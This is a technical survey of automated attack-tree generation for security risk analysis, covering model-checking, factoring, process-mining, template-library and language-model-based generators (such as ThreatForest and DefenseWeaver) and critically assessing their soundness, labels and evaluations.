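For a more realistic test, Huistra modelled a data centre in which the attacker wants a file on a virtual machine. The attacker starts on the street and on the internet, and can get credentials from staff such as cleaners and maintenance workers. Eleven rules describe the possible steps. When the attacker moves through the building, the model drops their old position, but it keeps the old position when they log in to another machine, since a person can use several machines at once. The program found 40 attacks, including some that combine physical and digital steps.

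Huistra then added an alarm. If the attacker bypasses any check, all the checks stop accepting credentials, so stolen passwords and keys become useless. The number of attacks fell, as expected. A monotone model would not capture this effect. The alarm required changes to the rules but not to the generator.

Huistra was the only tester and checked the trees by hand. The leaves have labels such as "Digital move[n0;n2;n5]", which an analyst has to look up in the model. The program has three further limits:

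- **Rules cannot add or remove nodes.** An attacker can take an existing key but cannot make a new one. Huistra considers this a gap in the program and not in the method.
- **Rules cannot depend on the absence of something that may change.** A rule can require that a door has no lock only if no other rule adds or removes locks. A modeller can sometimes avoid the problem by representing the absence as a fact, such as "the alarm is off", which another rule removes.
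- **Loops never end.** If the attacker can walk back and forth between two rooms, each move creates a new edge with a longer history, and the program continues indefinitely.

Huistra handles loops by stopping the program after a fixed number of rounds. If the limit is too low, the tree is incomplete because it omits the longest attacks. If it is too high, the program wastes time repeating the same loops.

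## Computing the smallest correctly labelled tree

After a program finds the attacks on a system, it still has to arrange them in a tree, preferably one more useful than a flat tree with one branch for each attack. It must also label the inner nodes. In the trees of Vigo and colleagues, these nodes only show how their children combine.

In their 2023 paper, Gadyatskaya and colleagues treat the arrangement as an optimisation problem. The input is a finite list of attacks and a record of which goals each attack achieves. The output should be a tree that shows exactly these attacks, gives every node the most specific correct label, and has as few nodes as possible. They chose the number of nodes because it objectively measures how much an analyst has to read, though their definition would also work with another measure, such as the tree's depth. Leaving out some attacks would make the tree smaller,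 but it would then be incomplete.

### The attacks that a tree shows

Comparing trees requires an exact definition of the attacks they show. Gadyatskaya and colleagues represent each attack as a series-parallel graph. The simplest such graph is a single arrow that stands for one step. Two operations build larger graphs from smaller ones:

- **Sequential composition, G · H,** joins the end of G to the start of H, so H happens after G.
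- **Parallel composition, G ∥ H,** joins the two starts and the two ends, so both must happen but neither has to come first.

The meaning of a tree is a set of these graphs, one for each attack. A program can compute it from the leaves upwards:

| Node | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Leaf | One graph with a single step |
| OR | All the graphs of all its children |
| SAND | Every sequence that takes one graph from each child, in the given order |
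| AND | Every parallel combination that takes one graph from each child |

In the server example, let w stand for waiting until the user connects, e for eavesdropping, b for brute force, x for the exploit and l for logging in. The node "Eavesdrop on a user" then means {w·e}, "Get a credential" means {w·e, b, x}, and the root means {w·e·l, b·l, x·l}. The flat tree, with its 11 nodes, has the same meaning.

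The number of attacks under an OR is the sum of the numbers under its children, while under a SAND or an AND it is the product. For example, a SAND over one OR with three choices and another with four represents 12 attacks with ten nodes, whereas a flat tree of the same attacks needs 37.Trees are therefore smaller when they have SANDs and ANDs near the root wherever the attacks allow it.

This definition does not depend on the labels of the inner nodes. Renaming "Get a credential" to "Log out" would not change the tree's meaning, so a proof of soundness does not guarantee that the labels make sense.

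### Correct labels and optimal labels

For any goal g, let attacks(g) be the set of all attacks that achieve it. A tree is correctly labelled if every node with label g satisfies

meaning of the node ⊆ attacks(g)

where ⊆ means that every attack in the first set is also in the second. Gadyatskaya and colleagues note that earlier work by Mantel and Probst required this only of the root.

A label should be as narrow as possible as well as correct. If every inner node of the flat server tree has the label "Gain unauthorised access to the server", the tree is correctly labelled, but the analyst cannot tell from the labels how the branches differ. A label's missing attacks are those that achieve the goal it names but do not appear below the node. A correct label is optimal if no other correct label has a set of missing attacks that is a proper subset of its own.

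Take the node above "wait" and "eavesdrop". "Get a credential" is a correct label for it, but brute force and the exploit also achieve that goal, so a reader might expect to find them below this node. Only w·e achieves "Eavesdrop on a user", so this label has no missing attacks and is optimal. (The paper's own run of the algorithm gives this node the broader label, then describes the result as identical to the original tree, which has the narrower one. By the paper's definition, the narrower one is right.)

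The definition assumes that the analyst already knows which attacks achieve each goal, but many analysts will be reading the tree to find this out.

### Factoring out common steps

The method for making the tree smaller resembles factoring in school algebra. If "+" separates alternatives, the three attacks on the server are

w·e·l + b·l + x·l = (w·e + b + x)·l

The right-hand side corresponds to the smaller tree: get a credential in one of three ways, then log in.

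Some of the usual rules of algebra don't apply. The order of a sequence matters, so a program can factor out only steps that attacks share at the beginning or end. Listing an attack twice adds nothing, so a + a = a. An attack must contain at least one step, so there is no equivalent of the number 1, and l + w·l cannot become (1 + w)·l. Gadyatskaya and colleagues knew of no factoring method for these rules, so they adapted one that engineers use to simplify logic circuits.

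The whole procedure works as follows:

1. **Label.** Find the best label for the whole set of attacks.
2. **Group.** A SAND produces only sequences and an AND only parallel combinations. If the set contains both, divide it into groups in which all the attacks have the same form and share a goal. Put the groups under an OR and treat each one separately.
3. **Split.** Divide every attack in a group into two parts in every possible way. For a sequence, these are a beginning and an ending.
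4. **Factor.** Look for a set of beginnings and a set of endings such that every combination of them is one of the attacks. Put the two sets under a SAND, or under an AND for parallel attacks. Any attacks left over become further branches of an OR.
5. **Repeat.** Treat each part in the same way until there is nothing left to factor. If the attacks in a part have no common goal, no correct label exists for it, so list the complete attacks under an OR instead.

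On the server, all three attacks are sequences, so they form one group. There are four ways to split them:

| Beginning | Ending |
|---|---|
| Wait | Eavesdrop, log in |
| Wait, eavesdrop | Log in |
| Brute-force | Log in |
| Exploit | Log in |

The program takes out the ending "log in" first because it goes with three beginnings, more than any other ending. This gives a SAND with the three beginnings on the left and "log in" on the right. Brute force and the exploit are single steps, and "wait, eavesdrop" splits only into its own two steps, so the three beginnings become the branches of an OR. The result has the same eight nodes as the tree drawn by hand.

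The method's pseudocode differs from the text in how it handles a program that can factor only some of the attacks. In the text, the tree combines the factors in sequence, but in the pseudocode it takes their union. An implementation that followed the pseudocode would turn "wait, then eavesdrop" into "wait or eavesdrop", which is unsound.

For this run, Gadyatskaya and colleagues also took the goals of each attack from the hand-drawn tree, so the program only had to put the labels back in the right places. For a new system, the goals have to come from another source. Some methods take them from expert-written rules, but Gadyatskaya and colleagues derive them from the system model.

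### Labels from changes of state

Each step in the system model removes some facts and adds others, so a goal is a list of facts to remove and facts to add. A series of steps achieves the goal if all these changes are in place at the end but were not at the start.

To label a node, the program works out the overall change that each attack below it makes, then keeps only the changes that all the attacks share. The result is always an optimal label. A goal that all the attacks achieve can contain only changes they share, and adding a change can only reduce the number of attacks that achieve it, so the narrowest such goal lists all the shared changes. Computing it takes a single pass through the attacks.

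For the three ways of getting a credential, followed in each case by the log-in, the added facts are:

| Attack | Facts added before the log-in | Fact added by the log-in |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The server accepts Eve's password | Eve is logged in |
| Brute force | Eve knows Bob's password | Eve is logged in |
| Wait and eavesdrop | Bob is logged in; Eve knows Bob's password | Eve is logged in |

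All three attacks share "Eve is logged in", which becomes the label of the root. A node that covered only brute force and eavesdropping would get the label "Eve knows Bob's password". A person might have written either label.

The node "Get a credential" is less successful because its label is empty. The node covers all three rows but not the log-in, and no fact in the middle column appears in every row. By the definitions above, the empty label is correct, because every attack achieves a goal with no conditions. It is also optimal, because no narrower goal fits all three rows, so a proof that labels are optimal does not show that they are informative.

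Gadyatskaya, Jhawar and colleagues (2017), in *Refinement-Aware Generation of Attack Trees*, had run into this problem with an earlier version of the method. The tree they generated for a very similar server has the same shape as the one they drew by hand, but the corresponding node has no label. They suggest allowing facts of the form "there is some password that the attacker knows and the server stores". With "accepts" in place of "stores", this fact could also serve as the missing label for Eve, because it is false at the start and each of the three attacks makes it true. The modeller would still have to decide which facts of this kind the program should consider.

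The two versions also label sequences differently. In the 2017 version, the label of a SAND can contain only facts from the label of its last child, while the 2023 version uses the change that the whole sequence makes. For the eavesdropping node, the older rule gives "the attacker knows the password", and the newer one gives "Bob is logged in and Eve knows Bob's password". The older label is easier to read here, but if an attacker copies a file and then deletes the log, the older rule produces a label that mentions only the log.

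Neither version can label a node with something the attacker does and then undoes. If a thief switches off an alarm, walks past it and switches it on again, the alarm ends in the same state it started in, so the label for the whole sequence won't include the alarm. Leaves need the name of the action as well as the change, because brute force and the eavesdropping step both add the fact that Eve knows Bob's password. The 2017 tree shows both.

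### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

Gadyatskaya and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of groups in step 2 is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly in every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof turns any set cover problem into a grouping problem. In set cover, the task is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Each element becomes an attack and each set becomes a goal, and an attack achieves a goal exactly when its element belongs to the corresponding set. All the attacks have the same form. The attacks in a group must share a goal, so every group fits inside one of the sets, and the smallest number of groups equals the smallest number of sets. A program that could always find the best grouping quickly could therefore also solve set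 cover quickly.

The algorithm uses a greedy shortcut instead. It starts a group with any attack, adds others in no particular order as long as the group still has a common form and a common goal, and starts a new group when nothing more fits. This can produce far more groups than necessary. Suppose ten attacks achieve goal P and ten others achieve goal Q, and each attack on P also shares some minor goal with one attack on Q. Two groups are enough, but if the program happens to start each group with one of these pairs, it makes ten. The standard greedy method for set cover would avoid this, because it always picks the set that contains the most remaining elements.

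This matters less than it seems to, because all attacks that reach the grouping step share the goal of the node above them. Any group therefore has a common goal, and the program only has to separate the sequences from the parallel attacks. The hard cases arise when a list mixes attacks with unrelated goals and the analyst wants to cover them with as few trees as possible.

Factoring is hard even when all the attacks share a goal. In the 2017 paper, Gadyatskaya and colleagues draw the beginnings of the attacks as points on the left and the endings as points on the right, with a line between two points if together they form an attack. A common factor is then a block in which every point on the left has a line to every point on the right. In the server example, the largest block joins three beginnings to "log in". Finding the block with the most lines is a known NP-complete problem, and they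 prove that finding the best way to factor a set of sequences is equivalent to it. (Finding the attack with the fewest steps in a finished tree is a separate problem, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove is also NP-hard if the tree has shared nodes.)

The 2023 algorithm therefore factors greedily too, and it can miss the smallest tree even for four attacks. Suppose a thief can steal a staff badge, which opens the front door, the side door and the loading bay, or copy a contractor's badge, which opens only the front door. A tree with ten nodes can show this:

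- Enter the building (OR)
  - Use a staff badge (SAND)
    - Steal a staff badge
    - Go through a door (OR)
      - Front door
      - Side door
      - Loading bay
  - Use a contractor's badge (SAND)
    - Copy a contractor's badge
    - Front door

The algorithm starts well by pairing the staff badge with its three doors. But it keeps adding beginnings as long as they share at least one ending with those it already has, so it adds the contractor's badge and keeps only the door that both badges open. The other two doors go into a separate branch with a second copy of "steal a staff badge", and the resulting tree has 11 nodes.

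A set of attacks may also have several complete factorizations, whereas a whole number has only one set of prime factors. Suppose a thief must get past three guards by bribing or tricking each of them, and it makes no difference which guard is which. The four possible attacks differ only in how many guards the thief bribes. One tree for these attacks, with ten nodes, has an AND over three identical choices between a bribe and a trick. Another, with 11 nodes, has an AND over "deal with two guards in the same way" and "deal with the third guard in either way".

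Parallel attacks are harder to factor than sequences because they can be split in many more ways. A sequence of 20 steps splits into a beginning and an ending in 19 ways. If the steps have no order, any selection of them can form the first part, which gives 2²⁰ − 2 = 1,048,574 ways. Gadyatskaya and colleagues suggest arranging parallel steps in alphabetical order and factoring them as if they were sequences. This is much faster, but it misses common steps that are not next to each other. For the attacks p∥q∥r and p∥r∥s, the best tree has an AND over p, r and a choice between q and s, which takes six nodes. In alphabetical order, the program can factor out p but not r, because r comes last in one attack and in the middle of the other. The resulting tree has nine nodes, as many as a flat one.

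Gadyatskaya and colleagues prove that the finished tree's labels are always optimal. The method aims to preserve the attacks exactly, so the tree is only as complete as the list it starts from. They describe their own three attacks on the server as an illustration, not an exhaustive list. They have no proof that the tree is the smallest possible, or within some distance of it. They leave to future work how long the method takes on a large system. They also leave open whether analysts understand its trees better than flat ones, so they support using size as a measure of clarity only by argument.

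### Why plain traces produce no AND

If an attacker can steal a badge and copy a key in either order, a model checker returns two traces. Each trace becomes a SAND, and an OR joins the two. This tree has seven nodes, whereas a single AND with two leaves has three. The 2017 method doesn't use AND because each trace lists all its steps in a fixed order.

With more steps, the difference grows quickly, and factoring can even make the tree larger. Three independent steps can happen in six orders. A flat tree listing all six needs 25 nodes, while an AND tree needs four. Each step comes first in two of the orders, so the 2023 algorithm factors it out of that pair. This saves one leaf but adds a SAND and an OR. Doing this for all three steps increases the total to 28 nodes.

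The 2023 algorithm can produce ANDs only if some attacks in its input already contain parallel steps, and the system model in the same paper supplies only sequences. A method that records which steps depend on which, as Huistra's unfolding does, would be a better source. The factoring algorithm could then start from one parallel attack instead of thousands of traces. The literature covered here contains no test of this combination.

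### Later methods

More recent generators handle the arranging step differently. Eze and colleagues, who cite the 2017 paper, list all the paths to the target and merge those that begin with the same steps. This is simpler than factoring but shortens the tree less. It would not shorten the flat server tree at all, because the three attacks share only their last step.

*Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (Konsta, Di Federico and colleagues, 2024) starts from logs of attacks instead of a system model. Process mining reconstructs a procedure from records of people carrying it out. The Inductive Miner, an existing algorithm, examines which steps directly follow which in the log and summarises them as a process tree, whose operators include sequence, choice and parallel execution. A second program translates the process tree into an attack tree, turning a sequence into a SAND and parallel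 execution into an AND, so the method can produce ANDs from plain traces.

Konsta and colleagues prove that the translation preserves every sequence in the process tree, though their main method excludes loops. The proof does not cover the step from the log to the process tree, which is meant to generalise from the log and which the user can also set to ignore rare behaviour. The resulting tree may therefore omit attacks in the log or include others that never happened, whereas factoring aims to preserve its input exactly. The translation also marks every inner node as a "silent" action, with no useful label, so the analyst has to work out what each one achieves.

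To test the method, Konsta and colleagues took a published attack tree for getting around 802.1X, a standard that controls who can join a network. They simulated attackers who followed the tree, kept the successful attacks, and tried to rebuild the tree from each attacker's log. Two expert attackers each knew one of the two main routes. Each expert's log produced a single SAND that showed the route correctly but naturally left out the other. A log that mixed both experts' attacks would have been a fairer test of rebuilding the whole tree.

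Two other attackers tried steps largely at random until they succeeded, and their logs produced trees that looked very different from the original. In one of these attacks, only seven of the 12 steps were part of the successful route, and the process-mining algorithm could not filter out the other five. Factoring would not remove them either, because it keeps every step of every attack it receives. A generator should therefore reduce its traces to minimal attacks before arranging them into a tree, whichever method it uses.

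## Templates, attack libraries and expert refinement rules

Labels computed from changes of state can be correct but uninformative, as in the server example. Other generators take the tree's wording, and often its shape, from rules for breaking down goals, ready-made subtrees, or entries in a public catalogue of attacks, all supplied by people who have analysed similar systems.

### From an architecture model to a draft tree

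Engineers who plan a large system usually describe its functions and components long before there is a system to scan. In *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees*, Paul (2014) examined how much of an attack tree a program could build from such a description without extra work from the engineers. The study took place at Thales, a defence and electronics company, and drew on risk assessments for Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Some of Galileo's attack trees fill 40 pages, but the data are confidential, so Paul demonstrated the method on a car used as a taxi.

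The generator combines the architecture model, the project's risk assessment, and a knowledge base of threats from EBIOS, a French risk assessment method. Together they supply six layers:

| Layer | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feared event (the root) | Risk assessment, in a fixed sentence pattern | Loss of integrity of manual braking on the car |
| State and mode of the system | Architecture model, which lists when each process can run | Operating, with the engine running |
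| Type of target | Knowledge base | Hardware, software, networks, organisations |
| Entry point | Architecture model: the parts and people involved in braking | Brake pedal, braking control, driver |
| Threat | Knowledge base: threats that fit both the target and the kind of loss | Influencing or overloading the driver |
| Threat source | Risk assessment, checked against the architecture model | Someone with access to the brake pedal |

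The upper layers use only ORs. At the bottom, an AND joins the attack to its preconditions and, in some cases, to steps that cover the attacker's tracks. Paul keeps ANDs as low as possible because they make branches depend on each other, and these dependencies are hard to follow in a large tree. Factoring instead puts ANDs near the root, which makes a tree smaller. Neither Paul nor Gadyatskaya and colleagues tested their preference on readers.

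The labels are linked to the architecture model, so renaming a mode there would also rename it in the tree. The last layer was the hardest to automate. Paul's program rejects a threat source only if it is a known, non-malicious person with no known access to the entry point. It keeps everyone else, and an expert must then develop or close each branch. Paul calls this step the "least convincing" part of the approach. An architecture model describes what people are meant to do, but not what they don't know or can't do. A taxi passenger can get into the car, for instance, but the model does not show whether they know where the brake pedal is.

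Experts must also work out the more complicated preconditions. Malicious code that disables the brakes while the car is on the road must get into the car earlier, perhaps during maintenance. The garage mechanic plays no part in braking, so the program does not list the mechanic as an entry point. Bribing the mechanic to plant the code will appear in the tree only if the expert thinks of it. Paul leaves redundant components, attacks on data, and thefts of design documents during development to later work.

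### Folding attack traces with expert rules

In ATSyRA, a model checker finds the attacks and the expert supplies only the structure. Pinchinat, Acher and Vojtisek (2014), in *Towards Synthesis of Attack Trees for Supporting Computer-Aided Risk Analysis*, illustrate it with thieves who break into an armoury. The analyst defines abstract actions and the ways to carry them out. For a single room with a weapons cabinet, the rules include:

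- **Enter the room:** go in, or open the room and then go in. Either can end with closing the room.
- **Open the room:** type the door code, force the lock, or open the door.
- **Steal a weapon:** take the weapon, or open the cabinet first. Either can end with locking the cabinet.
- **Take the weapon:** pick it up, or close the door and then pick it up.

The program groups the steps of each trace under these actions, much as a parser groups the words of a sentence into phrases. There may be more than one way to group them. In the trace "type the code, go in, close the door, pick up the weapon", closing the door could be the end of entering or the start of taking the weapon. An analyst who dislikes the resulting tree can change the rules and run the program again. *ATSyRa* (2015) presents editors for this. *ATSyRA Studio*, a later version from IRISA, a research institute in Rennes, is designed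 to accept new kinds of system with little effort.

The last step merges the trees for the individual attacks, and merging can add new attacks. Suppose that in one attack a thief types the code, closes the door and picks up a weapon, and in another a thief forces the lock, unlocks the cabinet and picks one up. The merged tree has two ways to open the room and two ways to steal the weapon, so it contains four attacks. Pinchinat and colleagues consider this harmless because the extra attacks generally work too, as they do here.

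They will not work if a later step depends on how the thief carried out an earlier one. Suppose one thief steals a guard's keys, which fit both the door and the cabinet, and another forces the door and drills the cabinet. The merged tree is unsound because it also includes a thief who forces the door and then opens the cabinet with keys that nobody has stolen. Factoring avoids this error because it combines two sets of steps only if every combination is a known attack.

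The 2017 method by Gadyatskaya and colleagues takes a list of permitted refinements as input, along with the attacks. A tree is correct only if it shows exactly those attacks and every refinement in it is on the list. The program first looks for a SAND that covers all the attacks, using a greedy method for the NP-complete splitting problem described earlier. If it can't find one, it uses an OR. It then looks for a permitted label for the new node and returns no tree if there is none.

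The program can fail even when a correct tree exists. Suppose the attacks are "exploit, log in" and "brute-force, log in", and the experts have written rules for each complete attack and for the choice between them. An OR over two SANDs would be correct, but the program factors out "log in" first, finds no rule for "exploit or brute-force", and stops without trying the other arrangement. Gadyatskaya and colleagues had not yet implemented the method, and in their example they derive the permitted refinements from changes of state instead of asking experts.

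### Parsing a log with a library

*Library-based Attack Tree Synthesis* (Pinchinat, Schwarzentruber and Lê Cong, 2020) describes a method that builds an attack tree from a library of refinement rules and one trace, such as a log of an observed attack. The method needs no system model, and it finds a tree that explains the trace whenever the library allows one. Without a library the task would be trivial, because a single leaf that means "anything happens" would explain every trace.

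Their example is a museum with two cameras that monitor each other. A thief infects both cameras with a virus, and each camera stops monitoring the other at once but freezes only later. The two infections must overlap, or one camera will notice that the other has frozen and raise the alarm. The log records seven successive states of the museum, which the library explains as follows:

| States in the log | Goal that explains them |
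|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Disable camera 1 |
| 3 to 5 | Disable camera 2 |
| 1 to 5 | Disable both cameras (AND) |
| 5 to 6 | Enter through door B |
| 6 to 7 | Take the painting |
| 1 to 7 | Steal the painting (SAND) |

The program adapts a standard algorithm for parsing sentences. It works through every stretch of the log from shortest to longest, recording which goals explain each one and using these results to explain longer stretches. The tree for this log also contains door A, which the thief didn't use, because the library's rule for entering lists both doors. Without a system model, the program cannot check that door A exists.

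For a SAND with two children, the program only has to try each state at which the first child could end and the second begin. Children of an AND can overlap, so it may have to try every combination of stretches. A log with 20 states has 210 stretches, which gives up to 44,100 combinations for two children and about 86 trillion for six.

Pinchinat and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable tree exists is NP-complete. They show hardness by reduction from a known NP-complete problem, which asks whether one interval can be chosen from each of several packs so that together they cover a given range. Each pack becomes a child of an AND, and its intervals become the stretches of the log that the child can explain. If the number of children under an AND has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. They expect hand-written rules to have few children, but acknowledge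 that very long logs could still be slow to process.

### Templates for vehicles

Other methods don't need attack traces. Bryans, Liew and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Template-Based Generation of Attack–Defence Trees for Automated Security Analysis*, start with a map of a vehicle's network and a library of small trees, some of which include defences. Their program works in two stages:

1. **Build a frame.** Start with the target, for example "Compromise on-board computer". Add a child for each network or access point connected to it, then for each component connected to those, until nothing reachable is left.
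2. **Attach templates.** Compare every node's label with the root labels in the library, and attach each template that matches. Treat the new nodes in the same way.

The second stage always ends if the library is finite and no chain of templates leads back to itself. An analyst then adds missing attacks and defences by hand and can save them as new templates.

Bryans and colleagues used five templates to try this on a hypothetical self-driving car. The tree for the on-board computer has 25 nodes. They write that it "captures all possible attacks on the input vehicle models", but only the USB port and the diagnostic port have templates that describe an attack. The Bluetooth connection, lidar, camera, radar, GPS and engine controller have no such template, so each remains a single leaf such as "Compromise GPS".

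They also provide a quick test for undefended attacks. The test treats every leaf as achievable, and a defence cancels the node it protects unless the attacker can defeat that defence. No attack on the on-board computer succeeds under this test. One template attaches "intrusion detection" to the root, and the library has no attack against it, so this defence cancels the whole tree. The result would be the same however many attacks the six bare leaves concealed. The test also assumes that detecting an intrusion stops it.

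### Trees from public vulnerability data

Public databases can replace a hand-written library. *Streamlining Attack Tree Generation* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2023) uses three databases, which identify software products, list their known vulnerabilities and classify types of weakness. For each product and type of weakness, the program creates a small tree with an OR over the relevant vulnerabilities. It then joins these trees with a SAND if the weakness database records that one type of weakness can precede another, or with an AND if one type requires another.

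Pekaric and colleagues tested the program on a Wi-Fi driver with two vulnerabilities that security experts said an attacker could combine, and it reproduced the chain. This shows that the program can find a known chain, but not how many false ones it produces. A relation between two types of weakness does not mean that every pair of flaws of those types works together. For a product with ten flaws of each type, the program could generate 100 two-step chains, most of them useless. The chains also stay within one product, so they cannot show an attacker moving from a flawed web server to a database.

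The scores for these chains can also be misleading. The program averages the scores of all the steps, but a chain that needs every step can be no easier than its hardest step. One chain in a graphics library scores 2.4 for ease of exploitation, even though one of its two steps scores only 0.8.

*COTTAGE* (Yamamoto, Oya and colleagues, 2025) provides reference trees that users can search and copy from as they assemble their own attack trees. The tool turns each entry in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, into a tree with the pattern's name at the top and its prerequisites and mitigations below. It does the same for CWE, a catalogue of weaknesses, and can combine the two. It joins everything with ANDs, although one mitigation may be enough to stop an attack and an attacker may need only one of the weaknesses. Of the 549 attack patterns, 56 list neither prerequisites nor mitigations,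 so their trees contain little more than a name.

In a test, six students had 30 minutes for each analysis of threats to a government web application. They averaged 69 nodes with COTTAGE, 23 with a search engine and 21 with an older tool. The difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.056), and two students who copied many reference trees produced 292 of the 416 COTTAGE nodes. Because COTTAGE makes copying easy, node counts are a poor measure of quality.

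Yamamoto and colleagues also compared the students' trees with those of an expert who worked for about two days without the tool. The students found voice phishing, which the expert had missed. But they missed malicious code planted during development, and they didn't identify session hijacking or malware as ways to disrupt the service. The results suggest that a catalogue can help both beginners and experts, but they don't support the claim that the students' analyses were comparable to the expert's.

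### A component with no template

A label such as "Disable camera 1" is easy to recognise because a person wrote it. However, these methods can use only wording that somebody has already put in the library, and many of them can include only attacks that are already there. *Attack Trees: A Notion of Missing Attacks* (2019) points out that a generic tree may include attacks that don't apply to a particular system and omit others that do.

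Supporters of libraries reply that people can review and reuse them. Bryans and colleagues recommend that each manufacturer keep one library for all its projects and update every affected tree when somebody adds a template. In *Semi-automatically Augmenting Attack Trees using an Annotated Attack Tree Library* (2018), Jhawar, Lounis and colleagues add formal annotations to library trees so that a program can work out where each one fits. Reviewing a few hundred templates is easier than reviewing the trees for every product. But reuse spreads omissions as well as corrections, and reviewers who check each template may not notice that another is missing.

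Suppose a company writes a new service that copies AI model weights between training clusters, and nobody has written rules or templates for it. The methods would handle it differently:

| Method | What happens to the new service |
|---|---|
| Paul's layers | It gets general threats against software, but none specific to copying weights |
| ATSyRA | The model checker can still find attacks if the system model includes the service, but their new steps stay ungrouped |
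| Library-based synthesis | The program rejects a log if no combination of rules explains all of it |
| Vehicle-style templates | It becomes a bare leaf in the right part of the tree |
| Vulnerability fragments | It gets no tree until someone publishes a vulnerability in it |
| COTTAGE | It gets whatever general patterns the user finds and copies |

The reply therefore works best where the list of components, or the search for attacks, does not depend on the library. An analyst can see from a bare leaf where knowledge is missing, but cannot tell a missing fragment from a component with no known flaws. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which requires analysts to add attacks on an AI system's logic by hand.

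A generator could easily list every component that has no attack template (six for the car), but it could not detect that an existing template leaves out an attack. For example, the car's USB template requires the attacker to have access to the port, so it does not cover a driver who unknowingly plugs in an infected memory stick. Someone has to think of that attack and add it, or check it if a language model suggests it.

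## Attack trees written by language models

A language model can suggest attacks on a component that no template library covers, because it has learned from a large amount of text about software and security. It can also take source code, design documents and plain descriptions as input, which most other generators cannot. However, it does not derive branches by rule or search, so a branch may sound plausible without following from the system.

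### From a code repository to a set of trees

ThreatForest, which Leo and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services, starts from the code repository of a cloud application. It divides the work into stages, most of them run by language-model agents with their own prompts and tools:

1. **Scan the repository.** An agent examines the file list, the software dependencies and any infrastructure as code. It then summarises the application's services, log-in methods, data flows and deployment.
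2. **Write threat statements.** Each follows a fixed pattern: an actor with certain access can take an action, which has a stated impact and consequence.
3. **Write a tree for each threat.** Separate agents work in parallel. Each receives the summary and one threat, and splits the attacker's goal with ANDs and ORs.
4. **Match steps to known techniques.** The program looks for the closest entry in MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
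5. **Write countermeasures** for the matched techniques.
6. **Estimate probabilities.** Ordinary code estimates how likely each step is to succeed and combines the results up the tree.

After each agent finishes, ordinary code checks the form of its output. For example, it checks that every threat refers to components in the summary and that every step has a valid parent. If a check fails, the agent tries again. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot catch a well-formed statement that is false.

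People do that job. They can correct the summary, answer an agent's questions about the application, and remove, reorder or add threats. All three steps come before the program writes any trees, so experts first see the trees in the finished report.

One of the test applications is a chatbot that stores its conversations in a database. In one threat, an insider already has permission to read the database. On the tree's main path, the insider lists the tables, scans the chat history, extracts personal data and exports it. Each step is plausible, but the tree depends on the agent correctly identifying who has that permission.

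The parallel design also has a drawback. If one stolen role lets an attacker both steal data and gain further privileges, ThreatForest models the role twice, in separate trees, and no agent analyzes how the two attacks might combine.

### What the scores measure

Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications, including a travel booking site and a healthcare analytics system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, wrote the threats and trees. For each application, it produced 12 threats, 9 to 19 trees, and about 240 attack steps on average. The chatbot application had only 9 trees, so at least three of its threats had no tree of their own.

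Language models also did the scoring. Three raters, running on the same model that wrote the trees, graded every item, and a fourth agent could confirm or lower their grades. On their scale, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. Human experts could review the grades afterwards, but the published figures do not depend on that review.

For comparison, Leo and colleagues asked the same model to produce everything in a single call, with access to the same files:

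| Measure | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Quality of countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Technique matches judged defensible | 29% | 63% |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques per application | 89 | About 29 |
| Average cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Average time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

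The ten-stage design therefore improved breadth more than quality. It produced almost three times as many steps, and its trees were more even in depth, but it cost about six times as much. Nobody counted how many of the extra steps were real attacks on the applications.

The low figure for technique matches comes from a separate, smaller model called ATTACK-BERT. It converts each step and each catalogue entry into a list of 768 numbers, or vector, and the program compares two vectors u and v by computing

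similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program picks the most similar technique, provided that the similarity is at least 0.3. This threshold filtered out almost nothing. Of 1,585 steps that describe something other than a precondition, only one fell below it.

Leo and colleagues conclude that ATTACK-BERT is the bottleneck. They are probably right, but the comparison changes both the matcher and the steps being matched, because the single call matched techniques to its own 87 steps. A cleaner test would have Claude match the 240 steps that ThreatForest wrote. A wrong match can affect the rest of the report, since the probability estimates depend partly on the similarity scores, but it does not mean the attack is impossible.

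A judge from a different model family re-graded a sample of 56 items. Its grades were within one grade of the panel's on 97.6% of judgements and were usually more generous. This makes it unlikely that the panel merely favoured its own model, but both models could miss the same mistakes. Leo and colleagues do not claim formal soundness and did not separately measure how often ThreatForest hallucinates.

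### Searching the architecture first

DefenseWeaver uses an ordinary search program to work out how an attacker gets from one component to the next, whereas ThreatForest uses the language model for this. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, presented DefenseWeaver at the NDSS security conference in 2026. TARA stands for threat analysis and risk assessment, which regulations require of car manufacturers.

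Huang and colleagues' ASTRAL has a language model work out the architecture from a picture. DefenseWeaver instead requires a structured file that lists each component's hardware, software versions, connections and interfaces. The user also specifies the target and the attacker's possible entry points. The program then works as follows:

1. **Find the paths.** A search lists every route from an entry point to the target that does not visit any component twice. Components on no route drop out.
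2. **Cut the paths into pieces.** Each piece is one component with its incoming connections and a single outgoing one, so the model has only one local goal to consider.
3. **Write a small tree for each piece.** A language model lists the component's weak points, works out what the attacker must achieve there, and arranges the attacks under ANDs and ORs.
4. **Join the small trees.** Another agent connects them where components share a connection. It can ask for a rewrite if two trees do not fit together, and it removes attacks that the user has ruled out, such as cutting a cable.
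5. **Score the risk.** A third agent rates each step for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. A path is as difficult as its hardest step, and the tree takes the score of its easiest path.

The model underneath was GPT-4, which the team trained further on more than 1,000 small trees by experts.

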